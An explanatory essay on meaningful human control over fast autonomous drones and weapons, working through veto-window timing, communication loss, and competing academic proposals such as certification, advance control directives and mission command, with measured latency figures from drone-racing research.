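# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems that act faster than people can review

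## What a drone decides on board, and when a person can still stop it

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses some of its own actions based on sensor data. Examples include cars that brake for pedestrians and the guns on some warships that fire at incoming missiles. Small drones could also be autonomous once cameras and processors became light enough for them to carry. These drones can now detect an object, classify it and change course in a fraction of the time a person needs to look at the same image.

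People who worry about this speed often speak of meaningful human control. Roughly, the phrase means that people understand what a system will do, can shape or stop it, and answer for the result. Its exact content remains in dispute. The dispute is loudest over weapons, but much of the difficulty is a plain matter of time, and an unarmed drone shows it just as well. Before anyone can argue about law or ethics, it helps to know which decisions the machine takes by itself and how long a person has to overrule one. ("Decide" and "choose", said of a machine, mean only that software computes one output where it could have computed another.)

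### Sense, recognise, choose, move

A drone flies by repeating a short cycle. It senses by taking a reading, such as a camera image. It recognises by turning the reading into something its software can use, such as "obstacle within two metres". It then chooses an output, perhaps to brake, and moves, and the next reading registers the result. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation in general into much the same four functions, because a designer can automate each one to a different degree. Military writers use a similar model, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American colonel John Boyd formalised to describe how fighter pilots react.

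*NanoCockpit* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tiny drone took off 4 m from an obstacle and flew towards it. A neural network estimated from each camera image the probability that something was within 2 m, and the controller braked as soon as that probability passed a threshold. The network processed either 5 or 30 images a second, and each rate needed a different threshold. The experimenters used 0.30 at 30 images a second but only 0.05 at 5, because at the lower rate the drone got fewer readings before reaching the obstacle and had to brake on weaker evidence. A threshold that is too low makes the drone stop too early. Nobody intervened during a run, but people had chosen the thresholds beforehand, after flying the drone at the obstacle and recording the network's output without letting it affect the flight.

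Parts of the cycle also run at different speeds. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reviews drones lighter than 50 g. On these drones, the software that keeps the machine level runs about 500 times a second, while vision runs far more slowly. Designers therefore put a slow layer on top of a fast one. The drone in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) has a vision chip that analyses one image while the camera captures the next. The chip sends each result as an 8-byte packet to a separate flight controller, where a program checks for new packets every 5 milliseconds.

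All this computing happens on the drone itself, which is called on-board processing. In remote processing, the drone sends its pictures away and waits for instructions. For example, in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs* (2026), a small drone streamed video over Wi-Fi to an external computer, which ran the network and sent back a command to turn. The team's custom drone could not carry a computer to run the network because its camera used up the entire payload.

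Remote processing keeps the drone light, but it adds latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. Bala, Chanana and colleagues measured this delay in *The OODA Loop of Cloudlet-based Autonomous Drones*. Their drone encodes video and sends it by Wi-Fi to a small onboard radio, which relays it over a 4G network to a computer on the ground. The computer decodes and analyses the video, then returns a command by the same route. The round trip took at least 527 milliseconds, excluding the analysis.

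The radio link is the important difference between the two designs for human control. A drone that transmits its images has to wait for a reply, and a person can be stationed where that reply is produced. A drone that computes on board doesn't have to wait, so its designers have to add a pause if they want a person involved.

### Which decisions raise a question of control

Keeping level is the least controversial thing a drone does alone, and even hobby drones flown by hand do it. *All Eyes, no IMU* (2025) describes a drone that levels itself using only camera data and needed at least 200 updates a second for stable flight. No person could approve each correction at that speed, and nobody has a reason to want to.

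Avoiding obstacles gives the drone more to decide, because it now chooses its own path. Bala and colleagues had their drone weave through rows of flags towards a destination they had set, finding a new safe heading after each row. A bad choice can injure someone, so people have good reason to test the software and limit where the drone flies. But the drone doesn't change the purpose of the flight, so nobody needs to approve each turn around an obstacle.

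When a person picks an animal, a vehicle or a suspect for a drone to follow, the software has to find that object again in every new image. In the tracking tests by Bala and colleagues, a pilot first centred the camera on a small wheeled robot. The program then treated the detection with the highest confidence in each frame as the target. That works on an empty sports field, but with two such robots in view, the drone could switch from one to the other and end up following a robot the pilot hadn't chosen.

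In the most autonomous case, the drone itself chooses the object. A person supplies a description, and the software decides what matches it. On a weapon, this description is called a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target.

These cases differ in whether the decision determines who or what bears a serious consequence, and whether a person has already made that choice. The difficulty of the computation doesn't matter. Balancing on four rotors takes hundreds of calculations a second and worries no one, whereas a landmine "selects" its victim with a simple pressure plate.

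Counting a weapon's automatic functions is no better a guide, because the count can miss whether the weapon automates targeting, the choice people argue about. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon's functions into mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. Some precision-guided munitions perform all of these autonomously except targeting. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, automates only targeting, using motion sensors to detect targets, so a simple count ranks it as less autonomous than those munitions.

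### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms are usually used to describe a person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene after the machine starts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined these terms for weapons and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that they are effectively out of the loop.

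The Pentagon classifies these weapons differently. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by ..." as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes human-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), equates with on-the-loop weapons. A weapon that can operate this way therefore counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. The policy also does not require a human in the loop, although the political scientist Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement.

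A deeper weakness of the terms is that they depend on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. If the loop is all of driving, then the driver, who steers and switches the system on, is in it. If the loop is only keeping speed and distance, the same driver doing the same things is on it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the terms altogether. That seems a little hasty, because they usefully distinguish what happens if the person does nothing. The machine does not act if the person is in the loop, but does if the person is on it.

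Describing a person as in, on or out of the loop leaves out how much time they have to act. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose operator may override its choice of target but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human controls it. Real systems come close to this. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has an operator who certifies the target. DiNapoli quotes a former operator as saying that the job "starts to reach the limits" of human reaction. Calculating whether the operator has enough time to intervene is more useful than debating which label applies.

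### The veto window

Suppose a drone reports that it is about to act on some object ahead. For a veto to work, the video has to reach the operator, the operator has to look and judge, the order to stop has to travel back, and the drone has to break off, all before the action takes effect. In other words:

time until the action takes effect > video delay + human judgement + command delay + time to break off

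The veto window is the time during which an order to stop can still prevent the action. It closes before the action happens, because the order has to reach the drone and the drone then has to break off.

Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s reports an object 150 m ahead. It would reach the object in 6 s.

| Step | Assumed time | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.15 s | 3.75 m |
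| Operator looks and judges | 3 s | 75 m |
| Order reaches the drone | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| Drone breaks off | 1 s | 25 m |
| Total | 4.25 s | 106.25 m |

The veto takes 4.25 s and 6 s are available, so it works with 1.75 s to spare. The operator has to send the order within 4.9 s of the report. For the veto to work, the report has to come when the drone is at least about 106 m away. If it comes at 50 m, only 2 s remain. Machine delays take up 1.25 s of that, leaving the operator 0.75 s for a judgement that needs 3 s. The drone then arrives before the operator has finished looking, even though the stop button is still connected.

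The limit depends more on how long the operator takes than on the link delay. The assumed link delays are somewhat optimistic. Bala and colleagues measured about 0.32 s from camera to decoded video, and about 0.20 s from sending a command to the first movement of the camera mount. With those numbers the limit rises only from 106 m to about 113 m, and with no link delay it would fall only to 100 m. Three seconds suits an operator who is already watching the right screen, and each further second adds 25 m to the limit. An operator who needs six seconds is too late even at 150 m.

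The one second allowed for breaking off is also doubtful. To stop from 25 m/s in that time, a drone would have to brake at about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity, so the figure fits a swerve or a climb better than a full stop. Some actions cannot be broken off at all. A round cannot be recalled once fired, so a person can stop the shot only before the machine fires.

Better screens and faster radios would therefore help little. Earlier reports would help a lot, but a drone can only report what it has recognised, and thin or distant objects are hard to recognise. The network in the *NanoCockpit* experiment covers only the next 2 m. Flying more slowly would also help a lot. A drone that reports at 50 m leaves room for the assumed veto if it flies below about 11.8 m/s. At a range of 2 m, it would have to fly at less than half a metre a second, which is too slow for most users.

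### A lost link, and ten drones at once

The discussion so far assumes that the radio works. If it fails permanently, no veto can succeed. A short failure can also defeat a veto. In the example, if the radio cuts out just as the operator presses the button and stays out for more than 1.75 s, the veto arrives too late.

If no message arrives from the supervisor, what the drone does next depends on the default its designers chose. If it needs approval, it does nothing or flies home. If it needs only the absence of a veto, it carries on, and the supervisor has gone from being on the loop to being out of it. Designers can reverse that default, for instance by having the drone break off unless it has received a go-ahead by the time it is 25 m from its target. The drawback is that anyone who jams the radio can then stop the drone, which is one reason armies want drones that can finish an attack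 without a radio link.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), an American directive replaced by a 2023 version, prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from engaging targets during a communications failure unless an authorised operator had already selected them. The rule did not help an operator who selected a target, lost the link, and then saw a reason to cancel the attack.

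If the link is restored and ten drones report to one operator at the same moment, each 150 m from its own object, the operator can stop only the first. That veto takes effect after 4.25 s. The operator then spends another 3 s on the next screen, so the second veto takes effect after 7.25 s, more than a second after that drone has arrived. The other eight also arrive before the operator can review them. To veto all ten in turn, the operator would need 31.25 s, and the drones would have to report from about 780 m away. These figures leave out the effort of switching between scenes, which experiments with supervisors find to be considerable. Even with only two drones, the later veto fails if the reports come less than 1.25 s apart.

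The 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though never people, in local defence of manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These are the two cases discussed above, in which a supervisor has too little time or too much to review at once. The directive therefore let machines select targets in the situations where a supervisor's veto is least likely to be useful.

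The operator with ten drones can still stop them all with a single command, which needs only one judgement and reaches every drone in time. The command stops them without the operator judging whether any particular drone was right. People can make other broad decisions without hurry before take-off, such as how fast the drone may fly, what confidence level its software must reach, and what kinds of object it may act on. Firlej and Taeihagh call this control-by-design, as opposed to the "finger on the button". The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses this approach when it calls for weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions.

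This kind of control is only as good as the forecast of what the machine will encounter and do, and Firlej and Taeihagh warn that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. Still, at 50 m and 25 m/s, a person at the button cannot act in time. That leaves the question of what else people can control when they cannot review each decision.

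## Arguments about what makes human control meaningful

A person who has no time to stop a drone may still have chosen where it flies and what it is allowed to hit. Most of the argument over "meaningful human control" is about whether setting those limits in advance is enough.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the group with bringing the idea to the centre of the debate and cite a paper it published in April 2013. Article 36 wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Several governments that had shown little interest in a ban liked this formula, partly because it left so much open. Amoroso and Tamburrini still called the requirement "little more than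 an empty box" six years later.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) was a briefing for UN talks, written while Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. It starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

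The premise that pressing a button is not enough for meaningful control matters more than the premise that a weapon needs some human control. Hardly any weapon lacks human control altogether, because somebody always builds it and switches it on. But a person in the loop can approve every shot by reflex. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to agree on what control requires.

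### Two seconds to act

Suppose a base defends itself with small interceptor drones. An officer sets one drone's patrol area and target profile, switches it on, and gives a supervisor a stop button. An object that fits the profile then appears over a ridge, and the interceptor has two seconds to hit it before it reaches the base. The object may be an attack drone or a friendly one returning by the wrong route. With the delays assumed in the earlier example, the supervisor has 0.75 seconds to make a judgement that takes three seconds.

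For this interceptor, any definition of meaningful human control must either require that a person be able to intervene during the two seconds or allow the officer's earlier decisions to suffice.

At the UN in 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts, took the strict view that a person needs full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change there, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to abort the attack quickly. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) rejects these conditions but reports that most later proposals follow them. Nobody can deliberate in two seconds, so the conditions amount to a ban on the interceptor, however well it works. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful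 human control. One is a means of intervening that leaves the operator enough time to take in the information and decide, which the interceptor also lacks.

Horowitz and Scharre asked for less in their 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They required that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that testing and training make their control effective. None of these conditions requires a person to watch the last two seconds, so an officer could meet them before the object appears, though one can doubt whether anyone knows enough about a target that has not arrived yet.

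Roff and Moyes take a position closer to the primer's than one might expect from a paper that Article 36 helped to write. They want predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the purpose, the machine and the setting. They also want timely human action, and people who answer for the result. They include a capacity for timely intervention, but this may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean picoseconds. A program that calls off the interceptor when it picks up a friendly drone's identification signal would therefore meet the intervention requirement.

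An officer who switches on an interceptor drone for the night must do so while the information behind the decision is still relevant, but that information may become useless within hours. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks is also hard to apply, because it depends on what counts as one attack. If each interception is an attack, the officer has considered none of them individually, but if the whole night is one attack, the word "individual" means very little.

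### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approached the problem from theories of moral responsibility. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account of what it takes for a person to guide an action and answer for it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which van den Hoven co-wrote, restates the result as two necessary conditions that apply to people and machine together, as one system.

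The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with the example of a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity changes. Similarly, someone who takes new jobs only for higher pay is tracking money, whatever they say about the work.

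The officer at the base wants to hit objects because they threaten the base. The interceptor's software may instead track size, speed and heading, which usually indicate a threat. If a returning friendly drone matches a threat on all three, the interceptor will hit something the officer had good reason to spare. A long run of correct interceptions cannot reveal this fault if no such drone appeared during it.

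The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system have a proper moral and technical understanding of how it behaves, what it can do and what effects it may have. A supervisor of an automated car who doesn't know the traffic rules would not meet this condition. At the base, an engineer may know which shapes confuse the software while the officer knows which friendly aircraft are due back. If neither knows what the other knows, nobody has the understanding that tracing requires, even though the team has all the facts.

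Neither condition requires a stop button. An interceptor that nobody can call off may satisfy both, and one with an attentive supervisor may still fail both. On this account, an officer can exercise control in advance, but the standard is demanding because the software has to respond to the right reasons in situations the officer didn't specifically foresee.

The conditions are hard to build to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves ask who the relevant person is, and whether every machine would need some moral sense of its own. They propose four properties that engineers can work towards, which they illustrate with automated cars and hiring software. Applied to the interceptor, the properties look like this:

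1. **An explicit moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which their automation works. The authors add the situations in which it ought to work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. The interceptor's sensors may work just as well over a village as over the runway, but falling debris is a reason to keep it away from the village.
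2. **Compatible representations.** People and software need pictures of the situation that fit together. If the officer's map shows a corridor for returning drones, the software needs that corridor too.
3. **Responsibility in proportion to ability and authority.** A supervisor with 0.75 s should carry little of the blame for a wrong hit. The officer who set the target profile should carry much more.
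4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** Each action of the software should lead back to the action of someone who knew they were morally responsible. A log that ends in an officer's signature is worth little if the officer thought the form was a formality.

These properties are easier to check than tracking and tracing. But thirteen researchers arrived at them by discussion, without testing them on a working system, and words such as "appropriate" and "commensurate" don't specify how much is required. The third property is the most useful for fast machines because it rules out putting a powerless person beside the machine to take the blame.

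### A scale that depends on the weapon and the task

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for a single standard of human control. In their view, control must prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on protected people, keep someone legally answerable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. How much control this requires depends on the weapon and its use.

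They propose if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission (defence or attack, planned targets or targets of opportunity, people or empty equipment), its location (especially whether civilians are nearby), and how the machine works (whether it learns, loiters or belongs to a swarm). The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column shows what each level would mean at the base.

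| Level | Who does what | With two seconds to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Too late to intercept |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | Too late to intercept |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Too late to intercept |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort | Intercepts, and the abort order comes too late |
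| 5 | Software selects and attacks within a mission set at activation | Intercepts |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down rockets and shells. None of their suggested exceptions extends to level 5, so their account requires that somebody can intervene during the action.

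The scale gives conflicting guidance on the interceptor. The interceptor is defensive and its targets carry no people, which points to level 4. But it also loiters and may use a trained network to recognise objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini say such features should always push towards levels 1 and 2, at which the interceptor cannot work. They leave it to negotiators to weigh the two sets of features against each other.

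Even if the negotiators settle on level 4, two seconds is too little time for the supervisor to catch malfunctions, which is the job that justified having a supervisor. The supervisor can still switch the interceptor off after a wrong hit to protect the next friendly drone. This is a real advantage over level 5, but a much smaller one than the words "can abort" suggest.

Amoroso and Tamburrini have a good reason for distrusting control that is set in advance. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. That may work for a target they have already located and mapped, but a weapon that searches an area for a long time may meet conditions very different from those that justified its launch. The state still owes civilians a duty of care at that point, but nobody is in a position to fulfil it. A two-second interception has this problem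 at the end of a ten-hour patrol but mostly avoids it one minute after launch, so how long the commander's information stays accurate matters at least as much as how fast the machine acts.

### Deciding before launch

One argument for control in advance is that people decide badly under pressure. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. That is why automatic defences against rockets may fire by themselves. Pilots who have time to look also make fatal mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An air controller had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague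 talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". At the strategic layer, a senior person decides that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the makers must prove that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. A Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard when its target is a well-mapped building. Weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019, and Cummings conceded that engineers didn't know how to test such software for errors. Cummings would also end the legal protection that American arms manufacturers have against claims over battlefield accidents.

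The interceptor could in principle pass both layers without anyone watching during the two seconds. But another of Cummings's examples should worry supporters of certification. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse, but the coordinates were wrong because of faulty maps and a poor review. The error got through even though teams of analysts and lawyers take days or weeks to plan such missions. Cummings replies that the line of accountability was at least clear. That is true, but clear accountability does more to establish who was responsible than to prevent another such error.

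Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes recording the earlier decisions in an "advance control directive", by analogy with the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a patient wants once they can no longer decide. The control directive would record what an autonomous system may do while no person can intervene. Before signing one, a commander would work through the machine's decisions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow the simulation down for a fast system so that people could follow each step, and speed it up for a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, to keep people's attention.

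The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require records for later review. For the interceptor, a useful directive would have to specify how the software responds to an object that fits the profile but flies in the friendly corridor, because there won't be time to ask a person.

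Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients but that there is plenty of evidence they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that machines are easier to limit than illnesses, so people may be able to plan well for a narrow set of functions. That seems right for an interceptor over an empty range, but much less so for one over a town. Another gap in the analogy is that patients consent to decisions about their own bodies, while the people under the interceptor's flight path have not consented to anything. Devitt claims only that any weapon people do consider justified should have a directive, not that having one makes a weapon acceptable.

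Hepworth and colleagues drop the word "control" and borrow from mission command, a military practice in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the execution to subordinates. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes autonomy worth having and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack. UN negotiators have also changed their wording, but they keep "control" in their phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

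The main illustration is a fictional story about an unmanned ground vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, and it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

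Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and with a dying passenger it is one. It also shows how command differs from the advance control that Cummings and Devitt have in mind, which relies on limits that hold when the link fails. In the story, the vehicle's software relaxes a limit because it calculates that the commander's purpose requires it. An interceptor that did the same might leave its permitted area to chase a drone towards the village. Human subordinates earn such latitude through shared training and mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines. Their proposal may suit an ambulance, but for a weapon with two seconds to act, it removes the only form of control the officer still had.

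### Speed and opacity

In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Schwarz argues more pessimistically that neither kind of control leaves people much room to act as moral agents. The post appeared on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross and doesn't represent the organisation's position. Schwarz gives three reasons. First, people who work with computers tend to reason quickly and automatically, overlooking doubt and missing evidence, and they trust the machine's answer too readily. Second, trained software only takes in what someone has turned into data, and even its programmers may be unable to understand its calculations. Third, speed helps sell weapons, but it also leaves people less time to intervene. Schwarz accepts that meaningful human control may be a useful legal category, but warns against assuming that a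 legal definition preserves anyone's moral agency.

This argument is hard to answer when the human is a supervisor with a stop button, but only some of it applies to an officer who decides beforehand. The officer has time, and an organisation can make people reason slowly if it wants to. Opacity is still a problem, because an officer who can't tell what the software responds to can't know in advance whether it will attack a friendly drone, even after a month of planning.

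Several proposals could serve as replies to Schwarz, though most weren't written about Schwarz. Devitt's slowed-down simulations deal with speed, but they reduce the opacity only a little, because they show what the software does in the scenarios people thought of trying without showing why. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapons to explain their choices in terms the operator can follow, but they admitted in 2019 that this was still a research problem for deep neural networks. Roff and Moyes could answer that a second, simpler system may intervene. That helps if the simpler system can detect the error, for instance by reading an identification signal, but not if only a person would recognise it.

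Heller quotes Schwarz and agrees that people won't be able to monitor weapons that fight each other at machine speed, let alone swarms of them. Schwarz worries about the effect on moral agency, but Heller concludes that states should stop asking for real-time control and adopt the certification Cummings proposes.

### Whether people judge better

Heller's more basic objection is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger, when no such soldier exists. He cites a 1993 experiment in which naval officers assessed approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers looked for evidence that fitted the conclusion they had already reached, and neglected how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. Warnings and training do little to remove such biases.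 Heller also cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

People who program a weapon or switch it on have biases too, but they decide before the fighting starts, when they are rested and can consult others. Heller therefore expects certification to produce better decisions than supervision, and expects that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

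The complaint about the comparison with an imaginary soldier is fair, and it applies to the base. If the supervisor would misjudge half of the objects anyway, losing the supervisor's judgement matters less than it seems to. But evidence of human error doesn't show that machines would do well. Heller infers from the rapid improvement of sensors and AI that machines will surpass people. This may well prove right, but it isn't based on measurements of any weapon in combat. Planners with time to think can also share a false belief for weeks, as happened with the embassy in Belgrade. Heller's evidence supports moving decisions to calmer moments much better than it supports the claim that the machine will then carry them out well.

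### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept nearly all of Heller's argument. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law at least as well as soldiers, but still argue for a person who can intervene during the attack, because the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. For example, George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing a half-dressed enemy soldier run along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't feel like it. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile makes no such exceptions, so it would always use force to the full extent the law allows.

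Many writers have defended human control by appealing to compassion. Heller replies that soldiers also act out of rage, and that compassion can't stop them from killing people they have misidentified. Mercy may also harm others. British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War spared a German who was enjoying the spring weather, and their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

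Shany and Shereshevsky avoid part of this by resting their case on choice instead of emotion. They care that the outcome stays open until the end, for whatever reason, and that the people on both sides know it. But a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also able to shoot an unlawful one, and Heller thinks the second happens far more often. Shany and Shereshevsky don't claim that their argument is always decisive. A dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh it, and a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken it, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

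One argument for meaningful human control is that a person can show mercy to the target. On this view, control means that a person can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. Nobody can do that when a base has two seconds to respond to an incoming drone, but the drone has nobody aboard to show mercy to, so the argument gives no reason to require control there. It does give one if the incoming object might be a crewed helicopter.

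It then also favours approval over a veto, because withholding approval takes no time. An officer could partly get round this by deciding in advance to exclude from the target profile anything that might carry people.

### What has to be measured

Argument alone can settle some of these questions. Having a button to press may give a person no control, and a machine may still act on someone's considered decision even if it has no button. A rule requiring deliberation during a two-second action is a ban on acting that fast. There may be good reasons for such a ban, especially where people are the targets, but its supporters should defend it as a ban rather than as a way of supervising the machine.

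Whether a particular supervisor is worth having is a different kind of question. Suppose the interceptor has ten seconds instead of two, and would attack 1,000 objects, 990 of them rightly and 10 by mistake. The supervisor stops half of the mistaken attacks, and also stops 1% of the right ones. The veto then saves 5 friendly drones and lets about 10 attackers through. It does more good than harm only if hitting a friendly drone is at least twice as bad as missing an attacker. In general, a veto helps when

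mistaken attacks stopped × harm of each > right attacks stopped × harm of each attacker that gets through

How serious the two harms are is a matter of judgement, and the answer would be very different if the friendly aircraft had a crew. The numbers of attacks stopped are matters of fact that depend on how often the software errs, how quickly it can report, and how well a tired supervisor tells friend from enemy. Philosophers can't work those out from the meaning of "control". If the supervisor has only two seconds, both numbers fall to nearly zero, and the veto does almost no good or harm.

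Control that an officer exercises in advance also needs to be measured. This requires finding out how often the software departs from what the officer intended, and how soon after launch the officer's information about the area goes out of date. If that information stays accurate for ten minutes, an officer who renews the authorisation every five minutes has some claim to control a machine that acts in two seconds, while one who renews it monthly has very little.

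## Flight tests of how fast on-board processing responds

Most of the delays in the examples so far were assumed. Robotics laboratories have measured real ones, usually because they wanted drones to race, dodge or weave between obstacles. These delays range from a few milliseconds to more than a second. Much of the difference comes from the type of sensor and where the computing happens.

### Where the time goes

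Before a drone responds to something in front of it, the camera has to collect light, the image has to reach a processor, a neural network has to interpret it, a controller has to compute a command, and the motors have to change speed. Two papers give figures for racing drones that do all this on board. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone also called MonoRace. For comparison, the table also covers the drone that Bala and colleagues controlled from a computer on the ground.

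| Step | On board | Through a ground computer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure | At most 33 ms (Swift) or 11 ms (MonoRace) | Included in the 253 ms below |
| Image transfer | By cable inside the drone | 253 ms to capture, compress and send by Wi-Fi, 39 ms over the mobile network, 32 ms to decode |
| Inference | 40 ms for Swift's gate detector | 28 to 132 ms, depending on the neural network |
| Planning | A new command every 10 ms (Swift) or 2 ms (MonoRace) | Less than 1 ms |
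| Motor response | About 25 ms (MonoRace) | 30 ms to send the command, 173 ms until the camera mount moves |

The exposure times are upper limits, since a camera that takes 90 images a second can expose each one for at most 11 ms. The 25 ms figure for MonoRace's motors comes from the simulation used to train its controller. It is a time constant, the time a motor takes to complete about 63% of a change in speed.

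The on-board processing times can't simply be added together, because control runs faster than vision, as on the tiny drones described earlier. Swift keeps correcting its course while its gate detector is still processing an image. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at 40 ms for Swift and at 220 ms on average for expert human pilots. At 28 m/s, the top speed of MonoRace, a drone covers 1.1 m in 40 ms and 6.2 m in 220 ms. Racing pilots are also looking at the right image and know what comes next, so people who supervise other machines will usually be slower to respond.

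### How delay limits speed

Suppose a drone has to stop before it reaches an obstacle that its sensors detect at a distance d. During the delay T it keeps flying at speed v and covers a distance vT. It then brakes at a constant rate a and covers another v²/(2a). At the highest safe speed, the two distances together use up the whole sensing range:

d = vT + v²/(2a)

Solving for v gives

v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

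If a drone can sense obstacles 10 m away and brake at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity, its highest safe speed with a delay of 50 ms is 13.7 m/s. It flies 0.7 m before it starts to brake and needs the other 9.3 m to stop. With a delay of 500 ms, the highest safe speed is 10 m/s, and the drone flies 5 m before it starts to brake and another 5 m while braking. Making the delay ten times as long therefore lowers the highest safe speed by 27%.

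The next table repeats the calculation for other ranges. Its last column includes the delay when a person has to approve the manoeuvre, using the 3 s of judgement and 0.25 s of link delay from the earlier example.

| Sensing range | Delay of 50 ms | Delay of 500 ms | Delay of 3.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 5.8 m/s | 3.1 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 13.7 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| 50 m | 31.1 m/s | 27.0 m/s | 12.8 m/s |

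The slower machine loses almost half its speed at a range of 2 m but only 13% at 50 m. Reducing the delay below 50 ms helps little. Removing it completely would raise the safe speed at 10 m only from 13.7 to 14.1 m/s, so a drone that brakes for obstacles benefits more from a sensor with a longer range than from a faster chip. The person's delay greatly reduces the safe speed at every range in the table.

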